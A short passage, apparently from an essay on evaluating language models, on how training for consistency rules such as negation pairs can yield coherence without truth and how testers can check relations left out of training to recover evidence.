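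Experiments support one step of this argument, that optimizing for the complement rule can produce coherence without truth. The CCS probes that detected "not" are one example, and the dice probabilities that ran opposite to the truth are another. But these results came from small networks attached to a model. A language model trained on negation pairs might instead learn to form one judgment and use it for both questions, which would be a real improvement. We couldn't tell from the test score alone whether it had done this or had just learned to give opposite answers.

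Testers can recover some of the lost evidence by checking relations that the training left out. If a model was trained on "permissible" and "impermissible", they could also ask it for separate probabilities for "required", "optional" and "forbidden", which should sum to one. They could also reword the hospital's question or add irrelevant details. A failure is as informative as before, because a model that accepts both or rejects both of two contradictory statements is wrong about at least one of them, however the developers trained it.
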